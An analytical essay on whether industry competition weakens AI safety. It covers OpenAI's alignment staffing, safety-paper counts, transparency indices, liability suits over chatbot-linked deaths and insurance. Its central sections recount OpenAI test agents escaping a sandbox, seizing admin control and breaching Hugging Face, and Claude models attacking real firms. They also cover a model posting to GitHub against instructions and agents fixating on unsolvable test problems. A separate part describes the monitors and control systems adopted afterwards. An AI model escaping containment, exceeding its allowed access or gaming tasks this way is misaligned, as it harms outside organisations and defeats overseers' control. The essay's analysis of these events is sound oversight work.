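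OpenAI's mission alignment team probably doesn't belong on the list of losses, despite its name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere in early 2026. According to a description quoted by Ftrain, the team's job was to explain the company's mission to the public and to its own staff. Closing the team may have mattered for other reasons, but it didn't end any research on controlling advanced AI.

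Teams that worked on current models lasted longer than those that worked on future ones. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* reports that at the end of 2023, OpenAI had divided the work between Safety Systems, which dealt with misuse of existing products, and Superalignment, which dealt with future models. Although both groups faced the same rivals, OpenAI closed Superalignment within months, while Safety Systems still had its own head in the summer of 2026. We would expect this if competition favours work that helps today's product, but Sutskever's part in firing Altman is another possible explanation for Superalignment's closure.

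Even Safety Systems then lost some of its independence. Its head, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as OpenAI merged safety and research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). One executive would lead both, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). The following month, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

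A merger could help alignment researchers by giving them earlier access to the best models. It could also leave them without a senior person whose only job is to argue for them, which is roughly what happened to Superalignment after Sutskever stopped coming to work. OpenAI has not published how many researchers or chips it assigned to alignment before or after the merger, figures that would help settle whether the merger helped or hurt alignment research.

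OpenAI had not abandoned the subject. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had groups working on interpretability, on preventing models from scheming, and on "Automating Alignment", which had been Superalignment's central goal. But when *New Yorker* reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." A spokesperson's confusion about a phrase is weaker evidence than a list of teams, but the list doesn't show how large each team was.

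In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Neither side has published the messages in question, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

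David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He had run the team responsible for safety transparency and helped to produce system cards, according to *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Kommersant reports that his criticism was partly about long-term research. He argued that before developers build systems far more capable than today's, they need new science to ensure that more advanced models make safe decisions.

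### Papers, staff and money

Stories about one company's teams can't show whether the industry is neglecting long-term research. To judge that, we would want to know what share of each developer's staff and computing power goes to it, and how that share has changed. There appear to be no such public figures for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked on safety research, and five companies returned its survey. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI is the only one of the three leaders whose alignment budget we know much about, because the company made a promise and former staff complained. Its rivals may have treated their researchers better or worse.

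The best available measure is a count of published papers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled it up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
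| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the three leading companies published more safety papers as competition intensified, with 22 in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. At their early 2026 pace, they would publish about 48 that year. OpenAI published more in 2024, the year it disbanded Superalignment, than in any other year, though some of those papers must report work the team had already done. Google DeepMind's count fell slowly until 2025 and then seems to have recovered.

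The count covers more than long-term alignment research. It includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse as well as misalignment, such as tests for dangerous abilities. It leaves out papers on false statements, which helps separate it from ordinary product work. A small experiment counts as much as a project that took 20 people a year. A company that restricts what its researchers may publish will also appear to do less research, even if it does just as much.

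The count also can't show whether safety's share of research has fallen. Anthropic published 11 safety papers in 2024 and 20 in 2025. If, hypothetically, its research staff had tripled in that time, it would have published about 40 per cent fewer safety papers per researcher.

Some developers also pay outsiders to do this research, which partly answers Trout's point about spillovers, since a grant-maker wants everyone to benefit from the findings. The institute found no dedicated grant programme at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies, but it reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up for independent alignment research. It also reports that Google DeepMind distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year through a fund, and that Anthropic pays for four-month fellowships. OpenAI's non-profit foundation promised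 to invest at least $1 billion within a year, but this also covers medical research, and the foundation didn't say how much would go to alignment.

### The case that competition rewards alignment

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic. Petri holds realistic, multi-step conversations with a model, designed to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse. A separate model then scores the results. Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, said the tool gave his team "an alignment metric to hill-climb on" for the first time, meaning a score they could improve step by step. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, and that Anthropic, Google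 and OpenAI all made significant progress.

If he is right, automated auditing weakens the argument that competition draws effort away from work nobody can measure, because managers who can measure misbehaviour can reward the people who reduce it.

Customers have reasons to care about the same chart. A business that lets an agent edit its files wants it to follow instructions and report its failures. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, a fault that alignment researchers also worry about. By November 2026, the company was using the language of alignment to sell a product, listing the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on its *Safety* news page as "advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents".

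Competition for staff may also help alignment research. Leike left OpenAI complaining about a shortage of computing power and went on to lead alignment research at a rival. With only one developer, he would have had to stay or give up working on the most capable models. If one company neglects alignment research, the industry can still keep the people who do it, as long as at least one competitor wants to hire them.

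Rinehart himself calls xAI "a different story altogether", yet xAI sells to many of the same customers and faces the same rivals. Demand for well-behaved models evidently wasn't enough to make every developer improve. Rinehart also doesn't compare these developers with others under less competitive pressure, so the scores might have fallen just as quickly without a race.

Alignment also involves more than obeying customers. A model that does whatever its user asks is useful to an attacker, and a model can serve its user well while harming other people.

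### Do solutions to measured failures carry over?

Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies become safe mainly through trial and error, with each correction adding to what people know and making the next one easier. This is a good argument for working on the failures of current models, because learning why a chatbot lies about small things may prepare researchers for a system that lies about large ones. But trial and error only works if people notice their mistakes and survive them. Rinehart accepts that the trend of 2025 might not continue as models become much more capable.

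A safety score can also overstate progress. Imagine that a model can fail in 100 ways, of which an auditor can recognise 80. If the developer eliminates 72 of those 80, the score improves by 90 per cent, but the model can still fail in 28 ways, 20 of which the auditor can't recognise. As the score improves, the auditor misses a larger share of the remaining failures. The score would be even more misleading if models recognised a test and behaved well until it ended.

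In April 2026, Rinehart named OpenAI as one of the companies making significant progress. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kommersant reported that an OpenAI representative later blamed the company's incidents partly on inadequate measures for detecting misalignment and partly on models improving faster than expected. Better test scores had not prevented a serious failure outside the tests, though OpenAI's agents might have behaved even worse without the earlier work.

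Product training can also damage the tools that alignment researchers rely on. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. It corrected the mistake and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute argue that "detection is not prevention", a more basic objection to relying on such monitoring and on interpretability.

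Automated alignment researchers, which OpenAI set out to build in 2023, might make up for the shortage of people working on distant problems, but they would also make alignment research depend even more on computing power, which OpenAI's executives refused to give the Superalignment team. They would also be easiest to use on problems with a clear score, and models sometimes cheat on scored tasks, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

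People would still have to check the results. In its policy, as the institute quotes it, Anthropic expects AI systems to become "responsible for much of the research and analysis" behind its risk assessments, and acknowledges that such systems may be able to deceive people and obscure evidence. A developer in a hurry would have to decide how long its staff should spend checking findings that look good, and the checking could delay a release.

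## Are safeguards that customers cannot see weaker?

Customers would never know how carefully a developer had checked its safety research. The ranking is based on the assumption that developers under pressure will cut back first on safeguards like this, which buyers won't miss. We can test that assumption by comparing system cards with protections during training and internal deployment. Anyone can see when a system card is missing, even if few customers would read it, but hardly anyone outside the company can see those protections. If the ranking is right, monitoring of internal deployment (4 points) should be weaker under pressure than system cards (2 points).

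### Late and missing system cards

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released at least one important model without a system card.

| Model | Release | System card | Gap | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days | None known; the card came when more subscribers got access |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days | The first version was experimental |
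| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | – | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days | None known |

Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety and would publish the model card once the model was generally available. But the public could already use the "experimental" version, and a model can do harm as soon as people use it. The card, when Google published it, was short and did not mention the company's safety framework. OpenAI had a better reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1, since it already sold models that were stronger at reasoning, but it was still deciding for itself which of its models needed one.

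A late model card doesn't prove that the developer tested the model late. Writing up finished tests takes little work and need not delay a launch, so a developer gains little by postponing the card. It gains more by doing so when the tests are unfinished, but outsiders can't tell whether they were finished at launch.

None of the three companies blamed a rival. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, but published one for o3 when it launched that model two days later. Competition can hardly have changed in two days, so OpenAI's view of which models mattered explains the difference better.

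OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, its biggest launch of 2026, on September 3, the day it released the model. *How we measure alignment*, also from OpenAI, refers to system cards for the later GPT-6.2. California law now requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release, which has probably made exceptions harder to justify. But OpenAI usually published on time before the law existed, so its record is weak evidence of whether Google or xAI has changed.

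### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured disclosure more broadly since 2023. Their index scores each developer on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses what it pays the people who prepare its training data. Many of these indicators have little to do with safety, so the index is only a rough guide to how openly developers discuss risks.

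| Edition | Companies | Average score | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Searched for public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Asked companies for reports, using the same indicators |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Asked for reports, but gathered information on six companies themselves |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the figures for the first edition, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives those for the latest. The abstract of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the latest average as 40, which differs trivially from Stanford CRFM's figure.

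A large part of the fall from 58 to 41 comes from changes in the index. The researchers added four companies in 2025, all of which scored badly: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would have been about 50. This comparison is rough, because the 2025 edition did not include five companies from the 2024 edition. The researchers also replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without disclosing less than before.

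The share of companies the researchers approached that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent. Refusing is itself a small loss of transparency, but it can also make a company's score lower than it would have been if the company had taken part.

Differences between companies are more informative, since the same new criteria applied to all of them. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while four others lost fewer than 10. IBM and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, gained points. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, and Anthropic climbed from fifth to second.

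Anthropic and OpenAI compete for many of the same customers, so competition alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

Customers may still influence what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM found that the four developers selling only to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. A bank's lawyers might ask where the training data came from, but someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday probably won't. The gap fits the prediction about visibility, although companies that sell only to businesses may also have fewer secrets that a rival would want.

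Developers' secrecy could explain many of the low scores, even if their interest in safety has not declined. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI got no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Rivals could use those details, so competition gives a developer a reason to withhold them even if publishing them would cost nothing and customers would like to see them.

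### Protections that no buyer can check

A finished model may give customers the same answers whether the developer trained it in a secure sandbox or a leaky one. Some models have no customers because the developer builds them only for research. A cautious buyer could ask how the developer protects those models, but would have to take the developer's word for it.

Regulators may not see much more than customers do. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover a model used only inside a company. Outsiders are therefore likely to discover a weakness only when something escapes.

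In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it did not intend to release, could find and exploit software flaws. Agents running on these models were supposed to work in isolation, but they got onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had received several warnings:

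- In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test need not stop.
- On July 5, after the agents' activity had made the shared service crash, OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

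Agents began finding another way out the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also entered a customer's environment at the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service.

The test lacked several protections that OpenAI gave its customers: classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions for agents to stay within bounds, and an optional reviewer model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI later found that its product set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined.

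Some of these safeguards were missing on purpose. Testers measuring how well a model can hack have to turn off the filter that stops it from hacking. But a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person need not lower the model's score, so the purpose of the test doesn't explain why OpenAI wasn't using one. OpenAI already monitored reasoning elsewhere, mainly when staff used models to write code. It estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

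This is good evidence that protection was weaker where customers could not see it. It is weaker evidence of erosion, because OpenAI apparently never extended full monitoring to these tests, rather than removing it later. The models became better at hacking, and the sandbox did not keep up.

### Similar incidents

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It reported on July 30 that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). A setup error gave the models live internet access, although they had been told they were in a closed simulation. The models may have treated real companies as part of an exercise. Better isolation would have prevented the harm without making the models any less willing to attack.

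OpenAI also had trouble with a model its own staff were using, which could work alone for long periods and often looked for ways around restrictions. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that the model once posted publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although its instructions allowed it to communicate only through the company's Slack. OpenAI stopped using the model internally, added protections and then resumed limited use.

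That decision had a downside even though no customer was waiting for the model. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this reduced "internal acceleration". If a model helps OpenAI's researchers work faster, restricting it can delay every later model. Internal protections can therefore set a company back in a race, even if they never delay the model they apply to.

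By November, known incidents at OpenAI had reached 80, according to a statement from California's attorney general announcing a lawsuit against the company (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A count like this depends heavily on how hard a company looks and what it counts as an incident, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was less careful than a developer that reported three.

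### What the new monitoring costs

In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if the monitors raise a serious alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

OpenAI said monitoring uses computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between types of work. Inference means running a model to produce output. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as "a fifth of the machine", which makes it sound larger than it is. If monitored inference used 30 per cent of a company's computing power, for example, monitoring would add 6 per cent to its total computing needs.

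The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the 20% figure reflected internal research, so customers were not receiving an extra service in return. That is a lot of compute for something no customer asked for. In September, OpenAI also began monitoring customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, and said this monitoring had a "significant compute cost".

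The cost of monitoring may fall. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) describes the system as it stood by October. Probes that need little computing power first look for worrying patterns inside the model. They pass suspicious cases, along with a random 5 per cent of the rest, to another model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. More expensive investigating agents then examine whatever still looks suspicious. The same approach made Anthropic's misuse classifiers much cheaper, although the cost of monitoring an agent through a long task may be harder to reduce.

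OpenAI tested this system on a reconstruction of the July incident. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the real break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. OpenAI also knew what kind of behaviour to look for, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of escape would be.

In September, the sandbox failed again when a model in training found a way onto the internet. This time monitors were in place, and The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that they flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, and OpenAI then paused its most advanced training.

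In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that jobs can't run if Control Room stops working. Every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the planned protections are adequate.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) explains how these measures fit together. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and while it is unsure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Each model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also admits that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

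Once OpenAI staff start using a model for real work, it may have access to Slack, the company's code and more of the internet, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour and on monitors that detect when it goes wrong.

Outsiders will be able to check some of the safeguards that customers cannot see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations access to its internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. If assessors publish their findings, customers will be able to compare safeguards they could not see before, at least among developers that allow such access.

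### A cheaper model that is harder to watch

While OpenAI was expanding its monitoring, it released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card reports a decrease in "monitorability", meaning that bad behaviour was harder to detect from the model's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses recurrent depth, a design in which the model does some of its reasoning through repeated internal calculations instead of written words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that this can make a model much cheaper to run, at a time when many businesses are complaining about prices. The design also leaves less reasoning for a monitor to read.

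This is close to the trade the ranking predicts. Customers notice a lower price, but few would notice that OpenAI had become less able to read the model's reasoning. However, the evidence doesn't show how much of the decline came from the new design, or whether OpenAI adopted the design because of a rival. OpenAI also reported the decline in the system card and paid for more monitoring of Astra, so it didn't simply take advantage of customers not noticing.

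### Competition or inexperience?

Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitoring was missing because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The technical report supports him in some ways. The agents used flaws that nobody had known about, and OpenAI had no experience of large groups of agents organising an attack without being told to. Even after finding the damage on July 5, the incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Anthropic's mistake in setting up its tests also looks more like carelessness or unfamiliarity than a decision to save money.

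OpenAI had also given the agents a badly designed task. Of the 898 problems in the hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. The 198 made up 22 per cent of the problems but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed in their messages. During earlier training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in ways it hadn't intended. Checking for impossible problems would have been tedious, but it needn't have delayed a product for months.

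Inexperience explains the late May escape better than it explains what happened afterwards. By July 5, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure, yet it resumed the tests two days later. The company may have believed that its repairs were good enough. But a longer stop would also have slowed research on its most capable models, and competition makes such delays more damaging to a company.

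California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, favors haste as the explanation, blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". These are allegations by one side in a lawsuit, and a company can pursue growth recklessly without pressure from rivals.

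OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. If that is true, it weakens the claim that OpenAI's culture was unusually bad. But it doesn't help us choose between competition and inexperience as the cause, because the leading developers are all racing one another and none of them had tested models this capable before.

Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI was paying for monitoring that added about a fifth to the cost of the work it covered, although its rivals were as close as they had been in June. Competition had therefore not made the safeguard unaffordable. OpenAI raised its estimate of the benefit after seeing agents damage its own systems and someone else's. In terms of the keep-or-cut condition, the company had previously set the private benefit of monitoring much too low.

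Competition could still have contributed to that error. Staff who are rushing to finish the next model have less time to check whether the sandbox still works, and managers have no reason to give them more time for a sandbox that shows no problems. In the public accounts, nobody at OpenAI cites a rival or a deadline when deciding to let the June test continue. If anyone did so in a message, the lawsuit may reveal it.

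## Do courts, reputation and customers protect safeguards?

California's case against OpenAI concerns an attack on another company, but many other lawsuits against AI developers come from people whose relatives died after conversations with a chatbot. The ranking put protections for users at risk of self-harm ninth out of ten, among the last expected to erode, because lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers can all hurt a developer that neglects them. That score combined the three into one pressure, although customers sometimes favor weaker protections.

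### Lawsuits over young users

In October 2024, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented or famous characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of them. She alleged that the company neither told her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). The table lists later cases alongside the protections companies introduced around the same time.

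| Date | Legal event | What companies changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI adds crisis messages and promises a more restricted model for minors |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sue OpenAI over his death | OpenAI introduces parental controls in September |
| Autumn 2025 | More families sue Character.AI and OpenAI | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats |
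| Early 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several cases | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages; Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters |
| June–August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; Meta settles with nearly every state over social media | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens; Meta agrees to limits on Facebook and Instagram |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | None yet |

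The clearest link is between the Raines' lawsuit and OpenAI's parental controls, which followed about five weeks later and were of the kind the Raines had asked the court to order. The other links are weaker, because lawsuits were so frequent that almost any change would have come soon after one. The suits also drew publicity, and legislators were writing child-protection laws at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the response came from fear of damages rather than fear of publicity or regulation.

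Google was a defendant although it didn't run Character.AI. In 2024 it had licensed the start-up's technology and rehired its founders, in a deal worth $2.7 billion according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Google could also pay damages that would have ruined Character.AI. In March 2026, a father sued Google over its own chatbot, Gemini, after his adult son's death, and the next month Google changed how Gemini directs people to crisis services.

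A new safeguard may fail to protect the people it was designed for. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and said some of its protections didn't work as intended. In the tests, ChatGPT couldn't or didn't detect which users were children. OpenAI says the teen version reduces exposure to self-harm, violence and explicit sexual content.

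The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, raises a similar doubt. His parents say that on March 30, 2026, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, that it was aware of his age, and that OpenAI alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). He died 23 days later. No court has tested the parents' account. OpenAI had introduced parental controls six months earlier, but they only work if a parent knows about them and links the two accounts.

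Companies have also focused on minors more than the lawsuits have. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises a motion covering eight early cases against OpenAI, five of them over deaths. Two of those who died were minors, aged 16 and 17, and the other three were 23, 26 and 48. The public may accept restrictions on teenagers more readily, because adults resent protections that treat them like children.

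### Why a recorded conversation matters

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company fell short of reasonable care, that this caused an injury, and what the injury cost. Chatbots leave a record, which makes the first two easier to argue than they are for many products. The Habibs can point to a message sent at about 2:10 a.m. on a particular date and argue about what OpenAI should have done in the next 23 days, whereas few people harmed by polluted air could produce similar evidence.

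Diffuse harm can't be traced this way. In an invented example, 1,000 in every million people develop a certain illness each year, and a chatbot's bad advice raises this to 1,100 among its million users. The advice has caused 100 illnesses, but each of the 1,100 patients can show only a 9 per cent chance that it caused theirs, and civil courts normally require more than 50 per cent. If nobody can tell the 100 from the other 1,000, the developer may pay nothing. Very large harms are often easier to trace, but the company's limited assets cap what it pays.

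Even with a conversation log, the two sides can still dispute who was to blame. In reply to the Raines, OpenAI said that their son's own "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

The argument gets harder when the victim is someone other than the chatbot's user. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in 2025, the widow of one victim sued OpenAI, citing the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. Her case has a named victim and a record, but the harm came through another person's crime. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims,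 and OpenAI again asked for dismissal on or shortly before November 25 (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

These suits matter more for catastrophic misuse than the suicide cases do. A developer whose model helped somebody make a biological weapon would presumably use the same two arguments. If courts accept them, liability would protect a developer's users much better than it protects everyone else.

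The argument about products could fail. Another federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025, treating Character.AI's app as a product for claims about its design. That ruling doesn't bind the court hearing the shooting cases. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes how a California court made a similar distinction in June 2026. A jury had found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and the companies relied on Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what users post. The judge upheld the verdict because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Section 230 may help chatbot companies even less, since their own models write the answers.

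Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for dangerous conversations. The Habibs accuse OpenAI of failing to intervene although it was technically able to flag such conversations. A company that builds a better detector therefore gives plaintiffs a stronger argument whenever it ignores a flagged conversation. This could push the company to respond to every flag, but it could also make its lawyers wary of the detector.

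### What a settlement buys

The largest settlement so far concerns social media rather than chatbots. On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and restrict teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* lists the new limits, which include two hours a day across both apps unless a parent allows more, and no feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and it kept its personalised recommendations and targeted advertising, which critics consider the main problem.

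About $12.7 billion of Meta's $18 billion settlement with US states is guaranteed over ten years. That is $1.27 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's shares rose about 1 per cent on the day, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. Investors were presumably relieved, because four states had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion in penalties.

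The remaining $5.3 billion depends partly on whether other large platforms adopt similar protections. (Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026) gives a lower total, from court documents.) Meta said that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another", and urged TikTok and YouTube to copy its limits. If they do, Meta pays the states more but loses fewer teenagers to its rivals. The condition also gives the states a reason to pursue the other platforms.

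OpenAI made much the same appeal when the eight states sued it in October. It asked for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company". That argument suits a defendant, but it also follows from the keep-or-cut condition, since a court order against one developer raises only that developer's costs.

The states suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws want more than protections for children. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want to restrict the company's development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A judge may well find that this demand goes beyond a consumer case. But if it succeeds, legal claims over harm to users will have made possible a safeguard that mainly protects outsiders.

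Character.AI ran out of money while facing lawsuits over its chatbots, and filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of computing and staff costs, and that it hoped to resolve all the legal claims against it in bankruptcy court. Those included suits by Kentucky, which alleged that its chatbots encouraged self-harm, and Pennsylvania, which alleged that they had posed as doctors. The company's assets and liabilities were each between $50 million and $100 million.

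Lawsuits were only part of Character.ai's trouble, since its operations were also losing money every month. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says the company will wind down the platform if no suitable buyer appears. A shutdown would end the harm on that app, but lonely teenagers could still move to another one whose owner hasn't been sued yet.

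### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make liability work better. An insurer that expects to pay for a developer's accidents has reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge a careless company more. Trout hopes insurance will work this way, but many insurers have instead tried to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026.

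An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from a fault in one widely used model. Insurers normally rely on their customers' accidents being mostly unrelated, and that assumption fails when the customers all use the same model.

Some insurers, including Munich Re and firms at Lloyd's of London, sell specialist cover, mainly to businesses worried that an AI tool will make costly mistakes. That market rewards reliability, which customers already wanted. Developers seem to have much less cover than they might need. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure far lower. If a wrongful-death case cost, say, $10 million, that would pay for 30 cases. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens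 of private lawsuits.

### How long do embarrassed companies behave better?

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible business ideas and agreeing with people who seemed to be having delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, before any court or regulator could have acted.

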